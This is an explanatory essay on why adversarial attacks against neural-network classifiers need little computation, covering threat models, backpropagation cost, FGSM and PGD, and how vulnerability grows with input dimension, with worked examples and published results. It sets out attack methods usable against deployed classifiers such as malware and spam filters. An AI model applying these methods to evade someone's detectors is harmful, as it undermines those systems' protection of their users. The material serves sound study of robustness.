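# Why gradient access, smooth loss surfaces and transferability make neural network attacks cheap

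## What an attack searches for and how its cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer or one the attacker has chosen. Researchers have studied such inputs mostly in image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice, but the same problem affects spam filters and malware detectors. A program that follows the model's derivatives usually finds a working change within a thousand steps, and often far fewer, although even a thumbnail image allows more possible changes than anyone could ever try.

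### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one of k labels. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 32 by 32 image, the size in the standard test collection CIFAR-10, has d = 3,072. A 224 by 224 image, a common size for networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection, has d = 150,528.

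Counting right and wrong answers is too coarse a measure for training a network, so training uses a loss L(x, y), a number that falls as the network gives more probability to the label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.01 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and 4.6 when it gives it 1%.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and a norm measures its size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest size allowed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. A budget has to be stated with its norm because the same change can have a different size under each one. If all d coordinates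 change by ε, the L-infinity norm is ε but the L2 norm is ε√d. For ε = 8/255, the L2 norm is about 1.7 on a 32×32 color image and 12.2 on a 224×224 one.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack in the form that most later work uses:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Raising the loss does not always change the predicted label, but a high enough loss guarantees a wrong one. With k possible labels, once the cross-entropy loss exceeds ln k, the correct label has a probability below 1/k, so some other label must have a higher one. For ten labels, this threshold is about 2.3. Some attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label, with no budget fixed in advance.

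Norms only approximate what limits an attacker, sometimes poorly. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) argued that the distance measure should reflect the effort the manipulation takes. A spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning, and someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

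### Goals and access

A budget is one part of a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper points out that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often impossible to falsify.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a particular label that the attacker picked, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a bus. The mathematics is nearly the same, except that an untargeted attack maximises the loss for the correct label and a targeted attack minimises the loss for the chosen one. The targeted task is stricter because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not vice versa.

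The attacker's knowledge of the model matters more for cost. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the black-box setting by whether the model returns confidence scores for its labels or only the top label. Label-only access is the hardest for the attacker, and it is common because many commercial services withhold the scores. In grey-box settings, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

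Most evaluations of defences assume a white-box attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two reasons for this. White-box access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, and a defence that relies on secrecy puts the whole system at risk once the secret is out.

### Why the search looks exponential

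If an attacker uses the full L-infinity budget ε on every coordinate, each of the d numbers in the input goes either up or down by ε. This gives 2^d possible perturbations, which are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. That count has 925 digits for the 32 by 32 image, where d is 3,072, and more than 45,000 digits for the 224 by 224 image.

Restricting the search to corners loses little. If the loss were exactly linear in δ, its maximum over the cube would lie at a corner, because the loss would be highest with each coordinate at one of its two extremes. Real losses are curved, but when Moon, An and Song (2019) ran projected gradient descent (PGD, a standard multi-step attack) to convergence on CIFAR-10 in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, most of the resulting perturbations were at corners, although PGD does not require this.

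The length of a search depends on how rare the successful corners are, so a huge number of corners does not by itself make it long. If one corner in a thousand fooled the model, random guessing would need about a thousand tries whatever the value of d. The standard measure of robustness does not capture this rarity. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, illustrate this with a hypothetical defence that removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every input. Its worst-case accuracy would still be zero, the same as with no defence, since one surviving perturbation is enough to fool the model. They also note that under an L2 budget the successful set is far too small to measure by random sampling.

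Liu and colleagues calculate how many random corners are enough for an attacker guessing blindly to find one that points even roughly the right way, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the gradient of the loss. Their theorem guarantees a hit with probability 1 − δ after −ln(δ) · e^(Cdζ²) draws, where δ is the chance of failure, ζ the required similarity and C a constant of at least 1. With C = 1, d = 3,072 and an even chance of success, that is about 1.5 × 10^13 draws. (The paper prints 1.5^13, evidently a typo.) That many draws would be enough, but a normal approximation to the same similarity suggests that about fifty million would do. Because the exponent grows with d, either calculation gives a number with hundreds of digits for the 224 by 224 image.

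The same paper cites earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for only the top 20 to 30% of gradient components was enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker can therefore succeed without finding the single best corner, but she still needs some information about direction, and random draws provide very little.

Complexity theory seems to support the gloomy view. Moon and colleagues call the corner problem NP-hard because exhaustive search takes exponentially many queries, which is a weak reason on its own. Sorting a list by trying every ordering takes even longer, yet sorting is easy. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, provides better evidence. It studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known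 method is fast in every case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that the exact method of Katz and colleagues could take a few hours on a single input to a network with five input values and 300 hidden units.

Neither result establishes how much computation an attack needs. NP-completeness concerns the worst instances, and trained networks may not be among them. The verifier also has a harder job than the attacker, because she must show that no perturbation within the budget succeeds, while the attacker needs to find only one that does, even if it is not the smallest or most damaging. Mądry and colleagues found in experiments that gradient methods handled the maximisation reliably, although they wrote that one would expect it to be intractable.

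### Units of cost

The natural unit for measuring an attack's computation is one pass through the model. A forward pass runs an input through the network and produces its output. A backward pass computes derivatives through the network, which the attacker uses to get the input gradient, the derivatives of the loss with respect to every input coordinate while the weights stay fixed. A typical gradient step takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

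*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per input. This matches the limit of 1,000 steps common in earlier papers. Counting steps alone would have been misleading because some implementations make two backward passes per step where others make one, and some attacks restart or tune themselves as they run. Running time is also a poor measure. In the CIFAR-10 tests, two closely related multi-step attacks from different software libraries each used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but one took 692 seconds and the other 282.

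Passes through different networks take different amounts of computation, so the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, is the better unit for comparing models. A small network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, has 89,400 connection weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes roughly 180,000 FLOPs. A thousand forward passes take 180 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. A pass through a modern image network takes thousands of times more, and the computation needed for an attack grows in proportion.

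None of these units includes the attacker's own time. The attacker has to choose the loss function, notice when an attack has failed for a trivial reason and, if the defence is unusual, design a new attack. This labour can decide the outcome even when the amount of computation stays the same. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks on a scale where 100% means matching the smallest perturbations that any attack in the study found. On ImageNet models, under an L-infinity budget, one library's version of the APGD attack scored 97%, while the original code scored 39.1%. The two versions used different loss functions by default. A novice using the original code might conclude that the model was robust, although an expert might spot the problem in an afternoon. Computation and expert labour should therefore be counted separately, and a claim that attacks are "cheap" usually refers only to computation.

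### The cryptographic benchmark

Cryptography has the best-known example of a search that takes a great deal of computation. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an algorithm's security strength by the number of operations needed to break it, and the dictionary of SNIA, a data storage trade association, gives the scale, in which b bits of strength mean on the order of 2^b operations. *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys* (Orman and Hoffman, 2004) advises designers to estimate the minimum number of operations an attacker must perform, take the base-two logarithm, and choose a cipher whose key has at least that many bits. Each extra key bit adds almost no work for the user but doubles a brute-force search, so a 128-bit key leaves an attacker with 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. However, a system's strength depends on the attack that needs the fewest operations,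 so a large number of possible keys gives no protection if some method avoids searching through them.

### The 2013 discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen label to an image. Given an image x and a target label l, they sought the r with the smallest L2 norm for which the network labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. They called solving this exactly "a hard problem", so they approximated it by replacing the strict label requirement with a loss term. They minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) and searched over the weight c until the network gave the result the label they wanted. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose, gradient-based optimiser that long predates modern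 deep learning.

The attack worked on every sample tested and every network studied: small digit classifiers, the ImageNet network AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. On AlexNet, the root-mean-square distortion per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Random noise was far less effective than the optimiser. On a digit network of the size described above, the optimiser needed an average distortion of 0.058 to bring accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

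Biggio and colleagues had independently developed a similar attack, using gradient descent against neural networks and support vector machines (an older type of classifier) that screened PDF files for malware. The detectors proved easy to evade, but the researchers warned that descent alone could leave the attacker stuck in a flat region far from any real data, where the classifier's output is unreliable. They therefore added a term to the objective that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones.

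These findings raise the separate questions of why adversarial examples exist and why they are so easy to find. On the first, Szegedy and colleagues speculated that the misclassified inputs might form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense, like the rational numbers on a line, so that one lies close to virtually every test image. Even if this were true, it would not explain why they are easy to find, since a point can be very near and still very hard to locate. A cipher, for example, always has a key that opens it, and its security depends entirely on how much computation it takes to find that key. Mądry and colleagues allowed for neural networks whose adversarial examples exist but are hard to find when they described the defender's aim as a model with no adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily".

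## Why the gradient is cheap however large the input

An attacker learns almost nothing about direction from random draws, but the input gradient gives her a direction for every coordinate at once. Computing the gradient takes about as much work as running the network one more time, whether the input has four numbers or 150,528. The method is reverse-mode differentiation, which machine-learning researchers usually call backpropagation and also use to train the network.

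### One backward sweep, with numbers

An example network has four inputs, three hidden ReLU units and a single output score s. It gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), so the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−s). The input is x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4).

| Hidden unit | Weights on the four inputs | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Output weight | Derivative of the loss by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
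| 1 | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 | −0.31 |
| 2 | −1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2, 1, −3, 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The forward pass fills in the table up to the output weights. The score is 1.9 − 1.1 + 0 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 69% for the correct label and a loss of 0.371.

The backward sweep starts from the loss and works towards the input. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is the probability minus one, or −0.31. Multiplying this by the output weights gives −0.31, 0.31 and −0.62 for the three hidden units. The third unit is switched off, so a small change in its sum has no effect on the loss and its derivative becomes 0. Each input affects the loss through all three units, so its derivative is the sum of each unit's derivative times the weight connecting the input to that unit. For the second input this is (−1)(−0.31) + (2)(0.31) + (1)(0) = 0.93.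 The other three inputs get −0.62, −0.31 and 0.31. To raise the loss, the attacker increases the second and fourth inputs and decreases the other two.

The forward pass and the backward sweep each used 15 multiplications by weights, and a fifth input would add three to each. The sweep needs so few because it computes the hidden units' derivatives once and reuses them for every input. An attacker who traced each input's effect separately would compute those derivatives four times here, and 150,528 times for an ImageNet image.

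### The cheap gradient principle

Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that if a program computes any function in T additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, then 4T operations are enough to compute the function and all its partial derivatives together, however many inputs there are.

The factor comes from counting the work for one operation at a time. Suppose the program multiplies u by v to get z. The sweep multiplies the derivative of the result with respect to z by v to get the contribution to u's derivative, and by u to get the contribution to v's. It may also need an addition to combine a contribution with others that reach the same variable by different routes. Including the original operation, one multiplication becomes three multiplications and an addition. An addition becomes two additions. A multiplication by a constant becomes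 two multiplications, because the derivative with respect to the constant isn't needed.

This last case applies to the attacker, who leaves the weights alone, so they count as constants. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and by Baur and Strassen's count, adding the input gradient raises the total to two of each. Training also treats the weights as variables, which raises it to three of each. In the small network, this extra work is multiplying each unit's derivative by each of its inputs, such as −0.31 × 0.5 for the first weight in the table. For the digit network, whose forward pass takes 180,000 FLOPs, a gradient step on the input takes about 360,000 and a training step on one example about 540,000.

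Skipping the weight gradients also saves memory. Computing a layer's weight gradient requires the layer's inputs from the forward pass, so training has to store them. In a plain ReLU network, the input gradient requires only the weights and a record of which units were active. More complicated networks do need stored values for the input gradient, and storage in general grows with the number of operations in the forward pass. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) describes the usual remedy, checkpointing, which stores some values and recomputes the rest.

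ReLU units and exponentials fall outside Baur and Strassen's theorem. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) presents a version, published by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky in 1984, that includes exponentials. This version allows any fixed set of elementary operations whose derivatives take little computation, and its constant depends only on that set. ReLU adds a small complication because it has no derivative at zero, where software picks a value.

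Published figures for the constant vary. Griewank quotes a 1982 remark by the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe that the ratio is usually 1.5. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts it below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is often about 4 to 5. The figures differ partly because they count different things, such as multiplications alone or all operations. None of them depends on d. The result surprised specialists. Griewank recalls that in 1987 a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient took much more computation than the function itself, and he ended up rediscovering the reverse mode.

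The gradient takes little computation only when the function has a single output number, such as a loss. Griewank stresses that no similar rule holds for a function with many outputs, so an attack that needed separate gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet class scores could require up to 1,000 backward sweeps. The saving also doesn't extend to second derivatives. The full table of them for a 224 by 224 image has about 23 billion entries, and Gasnikov and colleagues estimate that computing it takes roughly d times as much work as evaluating the function, where d is the number of input values. Attackers therefore have good reason to use gradients and avoid computing exact curvature.

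### Finite differences

The cruder finite-difference method estimates a derivative by changing one input coordinate slightly, running the network again and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the coordinate. A full gradient takes d + 1 forward passes, one for the original input and one for each coordinate, which is 3,073 passes for the 32 by 32 image and 150,529 for the 224 by 224 image. If an input-gradient backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, reverse mode needs about 1,500 times less computation for the small image and about 75,000 times less for the large one. Cinà and colleagues limited an entire attack to 2,000 passes, which is too few to compute one finite-difference gradient for a CIFAR-10 image.

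The answer is also inexact. In the small network, raising the second input by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0094, giving an estimated derivative of 0.94 when the true value is 0.93. A smaller nudge reduces this error but, as Gasnikov and colleagues point out, increases the rounding error.

The backward pass retraces the program that computed the loss, so an attacker who can only send queries to a commercial service cannot use it. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) describes a family of query-only attacks that began with finite differences and later reduced the number of queries by sampling a small share of the coordinates.

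### How many steps the attacker needs

A standard argument from optimisation shows that the number of steps does not grow exponentially with d, at least for reaching a point where the loss surface is nearly flat. If it did, being able to compute each gradient quickly would be of little use.

Let f be the quantity the attacker wants to lower. In a targeted attack this can be the cross-entropy for the chosen label, which never falls below zero. Write f0 for its starting value and f* for a lower limit on it. Suppose the gradient of f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two inputs it changes by at most L times the distance between them. (L here measures how sharply the surface can bend, and is not the loss.)

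The attacker computes the gradient g and moves from x to x − g/L. If the gradient stayed the same along the way, f would fall by ‖g‖²/L. After a fraction t of the step, though, the gradient may have changed by up to t‖g‖, which leaves at least 1 − t of the original slope. Averaged over the step, at least half the slope survives, so

f(x − g/L) ≤ f(x) − ‖g‖²/(2L).

As long as the gradient norm is above some threshold τ, each step lowers f by more than τ²/(2L). The total fall cannot exceed f0 − f*, so the attacker reaches a point with gradient norm τ or less within

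2L(f0 − f*)/τ² steps.

The formula contains no d. With L = 10, τ = 0.1 and a starting loss of 4.6 (a probability of 1% for the chosen label), it gives 9,200 steps. If the attacker pulls each step back inside her budget, the count is the same, but L times the distance she actually moves replaces the gradient norm.

A grid search for an equally flat point needs many more points as the number of dimensions grows. If the gradient of f is zero somewhere in the unit cube, its norm is at most τ at any grid point within τ/L of that location, so the grid must have a point within τ/L of every point in the cube. With the same L and τ, this takes 71 points per side in two dimensions, or 5,041 in all, which is fewer than the 9,200 gradient steps. In three dimensions it takes about 660,000 points, and for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image the count has more than 10,000 digits.

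*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) proves that no general-purpose method can beat gradient descent by more than a constant factor in the worst case for high-dimensional functions of this kind. Faster methods exist under extra assumptions, and *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017) lists one whose step count grows roughly as 1/τ^1.75 instead of 1/τ² when the second derivatives also vary smoothly. In two dimensions, *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) gives a method that needs only on the order of 1/τ steps.

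Gradient descent has to take its steps one after another, because each depends on the gradient at the previous point, and running more queries in parallel is a poor substitute. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) considers an algorithm that can send any number of queries in parallel but has only about ln(1/τ) rounds. For a fixed number of dimensions d, it needs on the order of (1/τ)^((d−1)/2) queries. With τ = 0.01 and ten dimensions, that is about a billion queries, ignoring constants, while gradient descent needs on the order of 10,000 steps.

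### What the bound leaves out

The bound guarantees that the attack reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, but this may be a poor local optimum or a plateau where the attack has achieved nothing. It can even be the starting point. If the score in the small network were 20 instead of 0.8, every input derivative would be below 10^−8, and an attacker trying to raise the loss would satisfy the bound without taking a step. But an attacker can also stop as soon as the label changes, which may happen long before the gradient nears zero. The bound shows that dimension alone does not make descent slow, but not whether descent ends in a wrong label. The evidence on that comes from observed loss surfaces.

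L can also depend on d. For a single layer with weights w and the loss used above, L is ‖w‖²/4. If each weight kept the same typical size as the input grew, L would grow in proportion to d, and the larger image would need up to 49 times as many steps. Networks usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps L roughly constant for such a layer. Training then changes the weights, so L could still grow. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, studied this same initialisation and found that vulnerability still rises with dimension, which helps the attacker.

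A ReLU network has no finite L, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Dohmatob and colleagues note that the Lipschitz condition holds for networks with bounded weights and smooth units such as the sigmoid. For ReLU networks, they assume that the gradient barely changes within some distance of the input, and they report seeing this in trained networks.

Each step of the attack takes more computation on a larger image. The 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as the 32 by 32 image, so a network that applies the same filters across the whole picture does about 49 times as much work on it. The attacker's computation rises by the same factor, which is a substantial increase but far from exponential.

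### Attacks confined to a few dimensions

An attacker may not need all d coordinates. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran PGD on a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, but let it change only a random subset of the numbers in each image. They used 10,000 ImageNet validation images and drew a new subset for each. Under an L-infinity budget, the success rate dropped significantly only when the subset fell below about 10% of the coordinates, or roughly 15,000 out of 150,528. The success rates somewhat overstate the attack's effect because they include images the network already misclassified. The network's accuracy was about 73%, so the measured success rate would be about 27% even if the attack changed nothing.

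The experiments also revealed how budget trades against dimensions. If the attacker can use k of the d dimensions, her success rate depends almost entirely on the single quantity

ε · (k/d)^(1/q),

where q is 1 for an L-infinity budget and 2 for an L2 budget. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs 100 times the L-infinity budget, or 10 times the L2 budget, to do as well as before. Smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits followed the same rule.

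Godfrey and colleagues derive the rule from a linear classifier with weights w. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker can change the score by at most ε times the sum of |w_i| over the coordinates she controls, and a random 1% of the coordinates accounts for about 1% of the full sum. Under an L2 budget, the maximum change is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights over those coordinates, so a random 1% retains about 10% of the effect.

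The 10% figure therefore depends on how much larger the permitted perturbation is than the one the attacker needs. These experiments used only ordinarily trained networks, which an attacker can fool with perturbations well below the limit. If a network could withstand all but the largest permitted perturbations, the rule implies that losing even half the coordinates would hurt the attack.

Dohmatob and colleagues reach a compatible result for attacks restricted to a random subspace. A random subspace with k of the input's d dimensions contains about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. From this they derive a minimum success rate, which single-step attacks in random subspaces always met or exceeded in tests on simulated data and handwritten digits. They also cite SimBA, a query-only attack that changed as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet image and succeeded more than 98.6% of the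 time. A random subspace of that size contains only about a tenth of the gradient's length, so each coordinate has to change more to make up for the missing ones.

Working in fewer dimensions saves a white-box attacker no computation, because the backward sweep gives her all d derivatives anyway. It helps attackers who must estimate the gradient by querying the model. Restricted to 10% of the coordinates, a finite-difference gradient of the larger image takes about 15,000 forward passes instead of 150,529. A subspace chosen with some knowledge of the model can be far smaller. Dohmatob and colleagues computed gradient directions for 1,000 examples, extracted the dominant direction and used it to perturb a separate set of test inputs. The share of inputs that fooled the model rose rapidly with the perturbation budget, even though the attack used only one dimension.

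## The linear explanation and single-step attacks

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, the attacker could find the best of the 2^d corners by computing one gradient and taking the sign of each derivative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to work, and that this near-linearity is also why adversarial examples exist. Later evidence supports the first claim better than the second.

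### Many small changes in the same direction

The argument starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker may change every coordinate by at most ε. She raises each coordinate with a positive weight and lowers each one with a negative weight, so every change pushes the output the same way. The output then rises by

ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|) = εmd,

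where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each coordinate does not tighten as images get larger, so thousands of changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier would ignore differences below that precision, but a linear model adds them up.

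Designers keep neural networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to keep the units mostly in the straighter middle part.

An aligned change moves the output much more than a random change of the same size. If each weight has size 1/√d, the usual scale at the start of training, and the budget ε is 8/255, the aligned change moves the output by d · ε/√d, or ε√d. This is about 1.7 for a 32 by 32 color image and about 12 for a 224 by 224 one. If the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of ε, about 0.03, for both images.

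If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the output on the unchanged image is typically smaller than 1. The aligned change shifts the output by much more than this, while the random change barely affects it.

This explains why Szegedy and colleagues found noise so much weaker than their optimiser. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noise also gave little protection. They trained a digit classifier on images in which every pixel had moved up or down by ε at random. A gradient attack with the same ε still fooled it on 86.2% of test images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

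### The best single step

For a neural network, the input gradient g takes the place of the weights. Over a short distance,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can choose each coordinate's change separately. The best choice is +ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

δ = ε · sign(g).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each input value by ε, in the direction given by the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to that value. It takes one forward and one backward pass, and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

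The best step is different under other budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the general rule that, under an Lp budget, the best first-order step raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of absolute values, and L2 is its own dual.

The four-input network from the backpropagation example shows how the steps differ. Its score was 0.8, and it makes an error once the score falls below zero. The score changes by 2, −3, 1 and −1 per unit increase in the four inputs, respectively.

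| Norm of the budget | Best first-order step | Dual norm of the score's derivatives | Budget that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Change all four inputs equally | 7 | 0.114 |
| L2 | Change each input in proportion to its derivative | 3.87 | 0.207 |
| L1 | Change only the second input | 3 | 0.267 |

An FGSM step with ε = 0.12 turns the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4) into (0.38, 0.32, 0.68, 0.52). The score drops to −0.04 and the network gives the wrong label. The linear prediction for the score is exact here because no hidden unit switches on or off during the step. With a longer step, the third hidden unit switches on at ε = 0.267 and slows the fall in the score, so at ε = 0.4 the score is −1.2 instead of the predicted −2.0. In a large network, many units may switch within the perturbation budget, and the success of a single step depends on how far these switches turn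 the gradient.

### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on the networks of the time, mostly with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Confidence in the table is the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
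| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so maxout networks are piecewise linear, like ReLU networks. The averaged networks and the generative model were tests of rival explanations. Averaging should have cancelled any quirks of individual networks, and a model that learns what digits look like might have rejected unnatural ones, but neither helped much.

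An RBF unit responds to the distance between the input and a stored centre, so it is far from linear. The RBF network still made many errors, but with almost no confidence, which fits the linear explanation. This did not lead to a usable defence, however. When Goodfellow and colleagues built deeper networks with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack, the networks could not fit their training data.

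The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, which would be obvious in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that digit images are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to rescaled images, where it was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Goodfellow and colleagues also fooled GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, on a photograph with ε = 0.007, which matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

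"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" follows the FGSM direction from a single digit and records the ten label scores as ε grows. The scores move in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persist over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in isolated "pockets". An attacker needs to move far enough in a direction that has a positive component along the loss gradient, and doesn't have to find a precise point.

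FGSM's success rate is weaker evidence of linearity than this trace, because a single step can succeed even if the loss curves a good deal, as long as the gradient still points roughly the right way at distance ε.

### Growth with the square root of the dimension

Under the formula εmd, vulnerability grows in proportion to d only if m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that weights shrink as a unit gets more inputs. If m is proportional to 1/√d, vulnerability grows only as √d, as in the numerical example above.

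They proved that the same growth holds for deep ReLU networks at the start of training, largely regardless of the architecture. The proof assumes that each weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its unit, that weights within a unit are uncorrelated, and that weights in different layers are independent. It also assumes that each ReLU is off half the time, whatever the weights are.

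The derivative of a label's score with respect to one input is a sum over all the paths through the network from that input to that score. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and nothing otherwise. In the average of the squared sum, the products of different paths cancel. Each unit along a path contributes a factor of 1/n, where n is its number of inputs: 2/n from the variance of the weights times 1/2 from the chance of being on. In a fully connected network, the number of paths is the product of the hidden layers' widths, which cancels every factor except the first layer's 1/d. A typical derivative therefore has size 1/√d, and the sum of d such sizes grows as √d.

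The theorem describes the size of the gradient in untrained networks but does not prove that a step changes the label, which later theorems on random networks do. It also does not cover networks with residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that many modern networks use.

To find out what happens after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The larger images contained no new information, and the networks for all four sizes had the same number of parameters. Accuracy on unattacked images did not change with size, but the sum of absolute derivatives grew in proportion to √d, and attacks succeeded more often on the larger images. Training the networks to resist PGD weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall. Image size had much the same effect when they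 shrank ImageNet pictures instead of enlarging small ones.

They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of defence and plotted vulnerability against average gradient size. The networks fell on almost the same curve whichever defence they had, which suggests that the gradient accounts for most of the vulnerability at these budgets. But the budgets were only 0.5% of the pixel range for this comparison and 0.08%, a fifth of a brightness step, for the tests of image size. The common budget of 8/255 is about six times the first and 39 times the second. A linear approximation is most accurate over very short distances, so these results are weak evidence of how linear the loss is at 8/255.

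Training can also undo effects that the theory predicts from a network's starting weights. For example, layers that average neighbouring values should shrink the gradient. After training, networks with such layers were more robust, but their gradients were about ten times larger than predicted.

### The 2026 test of image resolution

Copying pixels enlarges an image without adding detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, instead shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used photographs of 15 classes of vegetable seeds and 30 classes of food, as well as AI-generated pictures that the network had to sort by which of ten generators had made them.

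For each collection and resolution, they trained four types of network under four conditions: no defence, JPEG compression of the input, denoising of the input, and adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. This made 192 networks, each trained on a single resolution. They then used a multi-step attack to search for the smallest change to each image that would fool the network. The table gives the mean squared change that was enough to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the images. The last column converts this to a typical change per pixel value, in brightness steps out of 255.

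| Images | Mean squared change at 64 × 64 | Mean squared change at 400 × 400 | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.67 × 10^−4 | 4.32 × 10^−5 | 6.6 steps, falling to 1.7 |
| Food | 3.16 × 10^−4 | 5.68 × 10^−5 | 4.5 steps, falling to 1.9 |
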